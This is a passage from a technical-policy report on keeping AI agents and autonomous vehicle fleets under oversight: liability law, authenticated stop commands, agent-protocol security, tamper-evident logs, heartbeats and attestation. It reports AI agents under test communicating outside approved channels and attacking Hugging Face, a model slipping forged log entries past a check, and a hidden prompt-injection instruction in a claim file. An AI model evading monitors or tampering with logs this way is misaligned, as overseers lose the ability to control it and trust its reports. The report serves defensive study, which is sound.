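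**Whistleblower protection** is more useful when the insider is a manager. A manager who turns off a noisy monitoring tool can probably get a subordinate to approve it, and may commit no crime because he acts for the owner. Someone is more likely to find out if technicians can safely tell a regulator. California's SB 53, for instance, prohibits large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious risks.

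Whistleblower protection has gaps. A technician may doubt that a court would get her job back, and to prove her claim she may have to copy logs that her contract requires her to keep secret. A good law would specify which documents she may take and to whom she may give them. Whistleblower protection works best alongside a legal duty to keep the monitor running, because a breach of that duty gives her something to report.

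### The AI system

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test communicated with one another outside approved channels and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI described the attack in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

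Prosecutors could bring several charges against a person who tampered with monitoring or control channels, but an AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own property, so it cannot pay a fine, and it cannot serve a prison sentence. Even if a legislature made AI systems legal persons, it would still have no penalty that they would try to avoid.

A developer can retrain or delete a system that tampers with its monitoring. This resembles deterrence only if the system predicts the consequence and changes its behaviour to avoid it. A system capable of that might instead hide its tampering better. Developers therefore have more to gain from making tampering impossible, or at least visible, than from threatening the system.

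The law has to influence the people who build and run AI systems, and existing criminal offences do this poorly. The offences in the Budapest Convention require intent, so if no employee intended an attack, there may be no offender, however badly the company supervised its AI test. The convention does require countries to make companies liable when poor supervision allows a crime, but the crime has to be committed by a natural person acting under the company's authority, which excludes crimes committed by an AI agent.

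### A purpose-built corporate offence

Legislators could fill this gap with an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing certain kinds of harm, similar to Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, whether or not prosecutors can prove that a director knew. The company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

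An AI version might apply when a system that a company develops or operates breaks into someone else's computer, blocks a stop command or suppresses a required alarm. The company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions, such as isolating its tests and keeping logs that the system could not alter. The penalty could be a fine linked to revenue and a court order to let in outside inspectors. If the delivery company's routing system hid a brake fault from the monitoring tool, prosecutors would ask what the company had done to prevent that, and nobody would have to decide what the system "intended".

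Companies would object that nobody yet knows which precautions count as reasonable. A jury that has just heard about 1,000 stalled vehicles may think any precaution inadequate. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by publishing standards and treating compliance as strong evidence for the defence, though companies might then do only what the standards require.

It is also unclear which company should be liable for the failure. One firm may train the model, another write the harness and a third run it in a delivery fleet. If all three are liable, each has a reason to take care, but each may also assume that the others are taking care. Liability should probably follow control, so that the firm able to change the harness is liable for a missing approval checkpoint, and the developer is liable for a dangerous tendency that it knew about and did not disclose. A developer that has let anyone download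 its model can no longer switch it off, which makes the offence harder to apply fairly.

Some lawyers would prefer to leave the matter to regulators and civil courts, which need less proof and can act sooner. Civil penalties like those in the American shutdown bill could deter a company almost as well as criminal ones, because a company cannot go to prison. A conviction, however, adds stigma, and the company may lose government contracts. That could matter to a firm that sells to hospitals or the armed forces, but hardly at all to a small one close to bankruptcy.

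The strongest objection is that a company that monitors poorly faces less liability than a careful one, which is also a problem with the reporting duty in the American bill. Without a correction, the offence would reward companies for weakening the channel it is supposed to protect. Legislators could lower the penalty for companies that report promptly, and could make missing logs count against the defence, so that a company would be worse off with no records than with embarrassing ones.

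They would also have to decide how to treat tests. A blanket exemption would excuse an attack on an outside company if it began in a laboratory, but having no exemption would discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour. One solution is to exempt whatever happens inside the test environment and apply the offence once the system affects someone who did not agree to take part. The Eagle S appeal suggests a further distinction, because the court excused the anchor's first fall but not the hours of sailing after the authorities had called. Similarly, a developer might have a good defence for the first few minutes of an unexpected attack, but a much weaker one if it kept the agents running after an alarm.

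## How can a command or a report be shown to be genuine?

A vehicle that runs a cryptographic check on every command can reject forgeries even when police cannot identify the attacker, or when the attacker is an AI system that no court can try. The check requires few resources, and cryptographers have understood it for decades. Many drones and software agents still accept commands without it, largely because their protocols make it optional.

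### One stop command, step by step

Suppose the operator's workstation and vehicle 412 share a secret key, a string of 32 random bytes that nobody else has, and the operator presses the stop button.

1. The workstation writes a message, m = (412, STOP, n). The number n is a counter, one higher than in the previous message.
2. It calculates t = MAC(k, m), where k is the secret key, MAC is a function that produces a message authentication code, and t is the resulting code. If anyone changes m, the old code no longer fits, and only someone who holds k can calculate a new one.
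3. It sends m and t. The key itself never travels.
4. The vehicle calculates the code again from its own copy of k and the message it received. If the result differs from t, it discards the message.
5. The vehicle compares n with the highest counter it has accepted so far. If n is not higher, it discards the message as a replay.
6. The vehicle brakes and sends an acknowledgement, a = (412, STOPPING, n), with its own code, MAC(k, a).

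The acknowledgement needs a code because an attacker could otherwise block the stop command, forge the acknowledgement and leave the operator believing that the vehicle had obeyed. If no valid acknowledgement arrives within about a second, the workstation sends the command again with a new counter. Even a valid acknowledgement shows only that the vehicle's computer accepted the command. The operator needs a report of zero speed to know that the brakes worked, and that report should carry a code too.

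A counter does not detect delay. An attacker might record a command, block it and send it ten minutes later. If no newer command has arrived, the vehicle will accept it because it has not received that number before. A timestamp solves this if the vehicle rejects old messages, but then the sender's and vehicle's clocks have to agree.

### The code in MAVLink 2

The MAVLink protocol carries commands and sensor data between small drones and their ground stations. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, both use it. Version 1 has no authentication. Version 2 offers an optional code, for which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives this formula:

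signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + CRC + link ID + timestamp)

The plus signs mean the sender joins the items end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. The header identifies the sender and the type of message, the payload is the command itself, and the CRC is a checksum that reveals transmission errors. The link ID shows which of the drone's links carries the message. The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must rise with every message, so it also works as a counter.

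The receiver discards a signed message if the code is wrong, if the timestamp is older than that of the previous message in the same stream, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. It therefore discards a stop command that is delayed by more than a minute.

MAVLink's "signature" is a message authentication code, since both ends hold the same key. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes it as HMAC, but HMAC is a standard construction that hashes twice, and MAVLink's formula hashes once. When a formula hashes only once with the key in front, anyone who sees all 256 bits of the result can calculate a valid code for a longer message. MAVLink prevents this by sending only 48 of those bits.

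Those 48 bits have 2^48 possible values, about 281 trillion, so a random forgery succeeds with probability 2^-48. An attacker who guesses at random needs 2^48 attempts on average, which takes roughly 9,000 years at 1,000 attempts a second. An attacker who keeps the message the same and tries each code once would need half as long on average.

A large fleet gives the attacker more chances. If he could make 1,000 attempts a second against each of 1,000 vehicles, he could expect one of them to accept a forged command after about nine years. A vehicle could raise an alarm long before then, after a few thousand wrong codes. The radio also slows him down. MAVLink radios typically carry between 19.2 and 250 kilobits a second. At the slowest rate, the 13 bytes that signing adds to each message would alone limit him to fewer than 200 attempts a second.

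### When someone steals the key

An attacker who has the key can calculate the right code on the first attempt, rather than having a one in 281 trillion chance of guessing it. A longer code would not help, because the attacker could calculate that too.

Stealing the signing key may take only a few minutes. PX4 keeps it in a file on the drone's memory card, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that anyone who has the card can read or change the file. Removing the card turns signing off.

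Replay protection can also fail in ordinary use. MAVLink advises developers to save the timestamp regularly, ideally once a minute. PX4 saves it when someone installs a key and when the drone shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. When the drone restarts, the timestamp then usually returns to its value from when the key was installed, so the drone may accept a genuine command that an attacker recorded weeks ago, at least until a newer one arrives.

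Even with signing on, PX4 also accepts three types of message without a code: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. These may come from equipment that cannot sign, and rejecting a real collision warning could be disastrous. However, accepting them without a code lets anyone in range forge them.

### Shared keys and key pairs

If all 1,000 delivery vehicles share one key, a thief who extracts it from vehicle 412 can command the other 999. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys:

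σ = Sign(s, m)

Verify(p, m, σ) = true or false

Here s is a private key that only the sender holds, p is the matching public key, m is the message and σ is the signature. Anyone with p can check a signature but cannot use p to make one. The vehicles need only the operator's public key to check her commands, so a thief who copies that key cannot use it to forge them. Vehicle 412 signs its reports with its own private key. A thief who copies that key can forge reports only from that vehicle.

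| Arrangement | What a thief gains from vehicle 412's keys | What the company must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key for the fleet | He can command every vehicle and forge every report | Replace the key in all 1,000 vehicles |
| A different shared key for each vehicle | He can command vehicle 412 and forge its reports | Delete one key from the server |
| Key pairs | He can forge vehicle 412's reports | Revoke one public key |

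Signatures also make better evidence than shared-key codes. With a shared key, the company could have produced any of the vehicle's reports, so a valid code cannot prove to a court whether the company or the vehicle wrote a report. A signature points to the one machine that held the private key.

Public-key signatures are larger and slower than shared-key codes. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, which the slowest MAVLink radio would need about 27 milliseconds to send, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for a 48-bit code. For encryption, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) recommends that drones use public-key methods to agree on a shared key, then use faster shared-key methods for the messages.

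### Mutual TLS

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, works in this combined way. Normally only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends mutual TLS for connections between the parts of an AI system.

Each end needs a certificate, a file that links a name, such as "vehicle 412", to a public key. A certificate authority, which could be a department of the delivery company, signs the file. When vehicle 412 connects, it and the server exchange temporary public keys, from which each calculates the same session key. The server then sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange, which proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate. The vehicle does the same. Each checks that an authority it trusts signed the other's certificate and that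 the certificate has not expired. They then use the session key to encrypt and authenticate every message, and a message counter lets them detect replayed messages.

This protection covers one connection at a time. The operator's command crosses two, from the workstation to the server and from the server to the vehicle, and the server handles it unprotected. An intruder on the server could change 412 to 421 and pass the command on over a secure connection. To prevent this, the workstation should also sign the command itself, and the vehicle should check that signature. The same applies to an order that passes through several programs before it reaches a software agent.

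### Issuing and revoking keys

Authentication cannot protect the delivery of the first key, because nothing exists yet to authenticate it with. Companies therefore install it over a connection they trust for another reason, such as a cable in a locked depot. MAVLink recommends USB or wired Ethernet for this step. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that its setup command sends the key as readable text, so anyone listening on the radio link at that moment could obtain it.

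The PX4 project has published two different rules for changing a drone's signing key. In one edition of its documentation, a drone accepts a new key only over USB. In another, it accepts one over any link, but once signing is active, the change must be signed with the old key. The second rule lets a company replace keys without recalling its drones, but it also lets someone who has stolen the old key install a new one and lock the owner out. In that edition, the drone also rejects key changes while it is armed (ready to fly). This prevents a lockout in mid-air, but it delays the replacement of a stolen key until the drone has landed.

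Revoking a key means making every receiver stop accepting it. If the delivery company used one shared key and had to spend ten minutes at each vehicle to replace it, the job would take 167 hours. Revoking vehicle 412's own key is much easier, because the company only has to update the server. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* describes such a server, which holds a list of authorised drones and their keys.

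An operator's key is harder to revoke, because the revocation has to reach all 1,000 vehicles, including any in a tunnel. The certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but a vehicle without a connection cannot download it. Alternatively, the authority can issue certificates that last only a day, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. But if the authority breaks down for more than a day, the vehicles will reject the operator's genuine stop command because her certificate has expired. The company could reduce that risk by having the vehicles pull over before the last valid certificate expires.

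### Requiring two approvals

One stolen key should not be enough to halt a whole fleet. The two-person rule for a full stop works better when the vehicles enforce it, which they can do by checking two signatures on the same message:

accept m only if Verify(p₁, m, σ₁) and Verify(p₂, m, σ₂) are both true

The public keys p₁ and p₂ must belong to different people. The message m should include an expiry time and name the vehicles, so that nobody can attach a colleague's approval for ten vehicles to an order for 1,000. If the server checked the approvals and then sent an ordinary command, an intruder on the server could skip the check.

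Requiring approval from two particular people would make an emergency stop unreliable. If each is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If any two of five supervisors can approve, enough are reachable 99.95% of the time. But a larger group also increases the risk from theft. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least two is 0.01% with two keys and about 0.1% with five. These calculations assume that the events are independent, which is optimistic, because one power cut can make several supervisors unreachable and one deceptive email can fool several of them.

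The command to restart the fleet needs at least as much protection as the command to stop it. Otherwise, an attacker with one key could undo a stop that two people had approved.

Two signatures would also suit a government shutdown order. A data centre could receive the public keys of several officials in advance and act on an order only if two of them had signed it. Regular exercises, like those in the British amendment, would show whether the keys still worked.

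For software agents, similar ideas are mainly proposals. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, recommends that different components propose an action, authorise it, issue the authorisation and verify it, so that an agent cannot approve its own request. The book is not peer reviewed and reports no empirical results. Its design separates programs rather than people, so it would not stop one person who controlled all the programs.

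### What agent protocols provide

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects language models to outside tools and data. An insurer's AI agent might use it to open a customer database. The 28 July edition of the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Developers who offer it over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without revealing the user's password.

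The agent's program first contacts the database server without a token. The server refuses and gives the address of an authorisation server, where the user approves the request. The program then receives a token that names the database server and lists the permitted actions, and sends it with every request. The database server must reject tokens issued for other servers, so a malicious tool that receives such a token cannot reuse it there. The permissions can also separate powers, for example by letting the monitoring tool read logs but not stop the agent.

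A token gives weaker protection than a message authentication code because the token does not depend on the message's contents. Anyone who copies the token can attach it to a different request until it expires. The integrity of the request depends on TLS, which protects only one connection at a time.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google proposed, lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its address, abilities and the authentication it requires. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that someone who substitutes a false card can redirect requests to another machine, remove the authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks.

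According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 of A2A added a place for signatures on the card, and version 1.0 specified how to make and check them. The method first puts the card into one standard form, because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the signature. Signing remains optional, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that the assurance exists only where agents choose to sign. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature also means little unless the receiver has decided which signers to trust, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked.

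A signed card authenticates the description of an agent, but it does not show that the description is true or authenticate the tasks that other agents later send to that agent. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) identifies ten ways to manipulate cards, including misrepresenting what an agent can do, and tests software that looks for them before a program contacts the agent. The best version caught 97.0% of the planted manipulations and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. Such software is useful alongside a signature, but an attacker can keep rewriting a card until the software accepts it, which does not work against a signature.

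*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), from the Brazilian air force's engineering institute, describes a design for the country's military. Every command would have to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, agents would verify each other's identity before exchanging information, and a person would approve any recommendation that affects weapons. The researchers have not yet built a prototype.

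### How many links use authentication

Drone makers have been slow to adopt MAVLink 2 signing. PX4 ships with it turned off, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes its uptake as limited. The survey attributes this partly to weak hardware, compatibility with older equipment and the difficulty of managing keys. The Dronecode Foundation, an industry group, claims that more than a million vehicles have used MAVLink, so many could be exposed.

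The American government has begun to treat this default as a vulnerability. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the national vulnerability database, records that without signing, anyone who can reach a PX4 drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer. The government's industrial security team rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The fix already exists, but each owner has to install a key and turn on signing.

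Software agents connect to tools and data through MCP servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live ones on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers without authentication that the team inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55% overstates the danger. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 records with customers' names and addresses.

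The team also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, the flaws concerned the automatic registration of new client programs. However, the sample was not random. It included only servers that offered automatic registration, and the researchers had to exclude 316 others because of strict company access controls. The test therefore probably missed the best-protected servers.

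In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 MCP servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which includes servers with fixed tokens because they also lack OAuth. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the gap does not show that security got worse. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

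Default settings seem to matter a great deal. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of every server, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere were open. The 35% figure is imprecise because it appears to come from only seven open servers out of about 20. Default settings are still a convincing explanation, since a developer on Smithery gets authentication without doing anything. A law requiring makers to turn authentication on by default might therefore achieve more than one requiring them only to offer it.

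These counts cover only links that strangers can reach over the internet. A company's private control channel may be better protected, or it may lack authentication because the company assumed no stranger would reach it.

### Where authentication stops helping

Authentication cannot keep a jammed link open, because a vehicle that receives only noise has no code to check. It also does not keep messages secret, which requires encryption.

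Authentication also cannot protect against an intruder who controls the operator's workstation, because the workstation will sign whatever he types. Some companies keep keys in a chip that signs messages without revealing the key. This stops the intruder from stealing the key, but he can still use it for as long as he controls the machine.

The same problem arises in the monitoring channel if an AI system can use the key that signs its reports, because it can then put a valid signature on a false one. The delivery company would do better to keep the key in a separate device that measures the vehicle's speed directly and that the AI system cannot modify. The signature would then come from a device that plays no part in the AI system's decisions, although someone could still tamper with the sensor.

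Finally, a genuine message can have harmful content. Padilla notes that agents read the descriptions of MCP tools as trusted context. Suppose the insurance company's agent opens a claim from the correct database, and the claimant has hidden a sentence in it telling the agent to approve the payment and skip the human check. Every signature is valid, because the server is authenticated and nobody has altered the file since the claimant sent it, but the agent may still obey the hidden instruction.

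The receiver therefore needs limits that apply to genuine commands too. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) concerns drones that take commands from a language model through MCP and MAVLink. The related DroneServer software includes a safety layer for an "untrusted commander". A delivery vehicle could likewise reject an order to drive at 90 km/h past a school, even one with two valid signatures.

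## How can operators tell that monitoring has been altered or cut off?

A valid signature shows who wrote a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether someone has deleted other reports from the archive or blocked them on the way to the monitoring tool. The delivery company can detect deletions by linking its log entries. It can detect blocked reports by having every vehicle send one at fixed times, so that a missing report serves as a warning. It then has to decide what a vehicle should do when the link goes silent.

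### Four linked log entries

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. The usual method is a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, each entry has a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry and a hash of its own:

own hash = SHA-256(previous hash + sequence number + text)

The table shows four entries from the delivery company's log. Real hashes have 64 characters, so these are short, invented substitutes.

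| No. | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, vehicle 412 at 38 km/h | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01, vehicle 412 has a brake fault | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 14:02, operator sends a stop command | b93a | 05df |
| 4 | 14:03, vehicle 412 at 0 km/h | 05df | e482 |

A verification program checks that each log entry's sequence number is one higher than the last, that the previous hash it records matches the hash of the entry above, and that recalculating the entry's own hash gives the stored value.

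Suppose a technician who ignored the brake fault later changes entry 2 to say that the brakes were normal.

| What he changes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2's own hash, because recalculating it gives 41c7 instead of b93a |
| Also entry 2's own hash | Entry 3's previous hash, which is still b93a |
| Also entry 3's previous hash | Entry 3's own hash |
| Also entry 3's own hash and both hashes in entry 4 | None, but the last hash is no longer e482 |
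| Nothing in the text; he deletes entry 2 | The sequence number jumps from 1 to 3, and entry 3's previous hash does not match entry 1 |

Someone who tampers with entry 2 can still pass every check by recalculating all the hashes from that entry onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Only someone who knows that the last hash used to be e482 can detect the tampering.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how well a hash chain reveals tampering when the attacker does not recalculate all the hashes. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic agent actions at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. The 90% detection rate depends on the choice of positions, since only one entry in 10,000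 is the last. But an intruder may most want to alter that entry, because it records what he has just done.

Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops anyone without the key from recalculating the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts, as expected mathematically when the attacker lacks the key. The logs had only ten entries, and the deletion test removed one from the middle, so it did not cover the loss of the last entry.

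An intruder who controls the machine that writes the log probably also has the key used to authenticate its entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey with a partial solution, in which the machine replaces its key after each entry and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon then cannot forge the morning's entries, but can still write false ones from noon onwards.

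### Merkle trees

Someone who wants to check one entry in a hash chain may have to process millions of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, with H as the hash function:

- L1, L2, L3 and L4 are the hashes of the four entries
- P = H(L1 + L2) and Q = H(L3 + L4)
- root = H(P + Q).

Changing any entry changes the root. Suppose the company's insurer holds the root and wants proof that entry 2 recorded a brake fault. The company sends the text of entry 2, with L1 and Q. The insurer calculates L2 from the text, then P from L1 and L2, then the root from P and Q. If the result matches the root it holds, entry 2 is genuine. The insurer doesn't need to see the other three entries.

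Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to this proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of 80 million events in which a proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain. Their tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), already applies this method, using Merkle trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. These logs protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents' actions. Anyone with a log's signed receipt for a certificate can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator cannot provide it, the IETF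 treats that as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

A hash tree is no better than a hash chain if the attacker can replace the whole log along with the tree's root. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that someone who can rewrite everything leaves no trace unless an earlier hash is kept outside the system for comparison. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the same organisation runs both the AI agents and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

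The delivery company could send its latest hash to the insurer every minute. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a day's worth takes about 46 kilobytes, however much data the vehicles produce. The insurer learns nothing about routes or customers from the hashes. If the technician rewrites the brake fault an hour later, the new log won't match the hashes the insurer already holds. He can change only entries from the last minute without being detected.

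A dishonest company could also keep two logs, showing the insurer one in which the brakes failed and the regulator one in which they did not. Each log would pass every internal check. To catch this, the insurer and the regulator have to compare hashes, and Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one such auditor is honest. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten of these split histories. They detected none with a hash chain or hash tree alone, but all ten when they compared the logs with root hashes stored outside the system.

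Bindschaedler and colleagues stored the roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that storing one root for every 100 actions costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum one. They concede that simpler services may be better when the parties have already agreed on whom to trust. A company with an insurer is in that position, so it probably does not need a blockchain.

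A log that nobody may alter can conflict with privacy law. The fleet's log, for example, shows where customers live. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted details of old entries but keeps their hashes, and records the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can then tell a permitted deletion from tampering.

### How well agent systems protect their logs

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four popular programs that give a language model access to a user's files, messages and other accounts. They were able to tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. The sample is small, and they mostly used the recommended default settings, so an expert might configure the programs more safely. They recommend that only the runtime, the program that runs the agent, be able to write to the log, and that the log use append-only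 or tamper-evident storage, as operating systems have allowed for years.

These defences work against a malicious user or add-on, but they do not help if the runtime itself writes a false log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the agent's harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

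Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, produced logs that looked complete but left out some of the model's requests to use tools.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to explain why a better seal on a log cannot reveal actions that were left out of it. An agent's log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Without the gateway's records, no test of the log could detect the missing email, because the log would look the same if the agent had sent only three.

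Reading logs carefully helps operators detect tampering only a little. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs and asked people and language models to find the altered logs. Groups of three people, voting by majority, noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered logs. One model noticed 85% but also suspected 42% of the unaltered logs, so checking its false alarms would be exhausting.

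An independent second record worked much better. The team kept a ledger, which the harness could not alter, of every program the harness started and all its traffic with the model. They compared the ledger with the agent's log in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Later, an AI model that knew the rules got 35 invented entries past the check. After the researchers tightened the check, all 50 further attempts failed, though it wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one program.

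The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the comparison may be harder for an agent that works for days. An operator who controls the ledger could falsify it, but the model's provider keeps its own copy of the traffic, which can be checked against the ledger. In the test, all 708 of the provider's records matched the ledger exactly.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made that assessment by reading the frameworks' source code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found that no framework fully met the standard.

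The delivery company could check its own log against its mobile carrier's existing records of when each vehicle sent data. If the carrier's records show 3,600 messages from vehicle 412 in an hour and the delivery company's log contains 3,400, someone needs to find the missing 200. A sensor owned by the insurer would be better, since it could also reveal messages with false contents.

### Missing reports

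Sequence numbers reveal a missing report as soon as a later one arrives. If the monitoring tool receives reports 5001, 5002 and 5004 from vehicle 412, it can detect that 5003 is missing. But if an attacker blocks every report after 5002, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. The problem is worse for a device that sends a message only when something goes wrong, because operators receive no message whether an alarm was blocked or nothing went wrong.

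Operators can detect a cut-off with a "heartbeat", a short message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still working and the link is still open. Each heartbeat needs an authentication code and a new sequence number. Otherwise, an attacker could cut off the vehicle and send the monitoring tool forged or recorded heartbeats. Each heartbeat could also carry the latest hash from the vehicle's log, so that the monitoring tool always holds a recent hash outside the vehicle.

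The company has to decide how many missing heartbeats should trigger an alarm. Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles sends one every second and the network randomly loses 1% of them. An alarm after three consecutive losses would go off about 86 times a day for no good reason:

1,000 × 86,400 × 0.01³ ≈ 86

Waiting for five consecutive losses before raising an alarm would produce about one false alarm every four months, and operators would learn of a real interruption only two seconds later. Real losses are less random. A vehicle in a tunnel, for example, may lose every heartbeat for a minute. The monitoring tool could allow for known tunnels, but that would give an attacker an obvious place to strike.

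The pattern of silence also helps operators find the cause. If 30 vehicles in one district stop reporting together, the likely cause is a failed mast or a jammer. If all 1,000 stop, the company should check its own server and cable first. The monitoring tool also needs to send a heartbeat to a separate machine, because it can't raise an alarm if it has crashed.

### Remote attestation

Heartbeats can continue normally after an intruder has replaced the software that reads the brake sensors. Remote attestation lets a device prove to another computer which software it is running. When vehicle 412 starts, a security chip records a hash of each important program before that program runs. The company's server later sends the vehicle a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature, confirms that the number is the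 one it just sent, and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot reuse an answer from before the software changed.

The same method could make agent logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which an agent sends requests to outside tools. An outsider could then check, without trusting the operator, that the gateway runs a published program that records every request. They have not built this, and the log would still miss any requests an agent sent to its tools by another route.

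Attestation shows that the vehicle loaded approved software, but an intruder can still exploit any flaws in that software after it starts. It also cannot show that a speed sensor is accurate. Every update changes the hashes, so if the company forgets to update its list of approved hashes, 1,000 properly maintained vehicles will fail the check.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. Crosby and Wallach warned in 2009 that systems based on trusted hardware depend on protecting it from an attacker with complete physical access. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that such an attacker can defeat the attestation hardware in some widely used server processors, in some cases by extracting the key that signs the hashes. Someone with that key can run altered software and still produce a validly signed statement that it is the approved version.

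Attestation is therefore good evidence of whether an intruder has tampered with a machine over the internet, but weaker evidence of whether someone who has the machine has done so, such as a thief with a stolen vehicle, a technician in a data centre or the delivery company itself. A regulator checking the company should not rely on attestation alone.

### What a vehicle should do when the link is lost

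Suppose each vehicle loses its link once in every 10,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running all day drives 24,000 hours, so it has 2.4 link losses a day. If every loss stops a vehicle, the company has about 876 unplanned stops a year, even without an attacker.

If vehicles stop whenever they lose their control link, an attacker can halt them by jamming it, but if they drive on, he can use jamming to keep a dangerous vehicle moving. The right choice depends partly on costs. If an unnecessary stop costs $200 and a stop command would prevent a $1 million accident, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of needing that command before the link returns is more than 1 in 5,000. That chance is tiny for a two-second interruption and grows as the interruption continues, which is an argument for a **grace period** during which the vehicle keeps driving and tries to reconnect.

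If 90% of losses end within 30 seconds, a 30-second grace period reduces unplanned stops from 2.4 a day to about one every four days. However, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time, and nobody can stop it remotely. An attacker can also keep jamming until the grace period ends, although transmitting for longer makes the attacker easier to locate.

A **local stop rule** sets where and how a vehicle stops without outside instructions. The vehicle could slow down after five seconds without a link and, after 30, pull into the nearest safe place, avoiding tunnels, junctions and level crossings. It should also brake for obstacles whether or not it has a link. This requires enough on-board computing and map data to drive a short distance unaided. The delivery vehicles would need these added because they normally rely on the data centre for guidance.

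| Rule | Ordinary fault | Attacker blocks a stop command | Attacker jams the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2.4 stops a day, some in dangerous places | Vehicle stops | Vehicles block the road |
| Keep driving | No stops | Vehicle keeps going | Deliveries continue while the vehicles can navigate |
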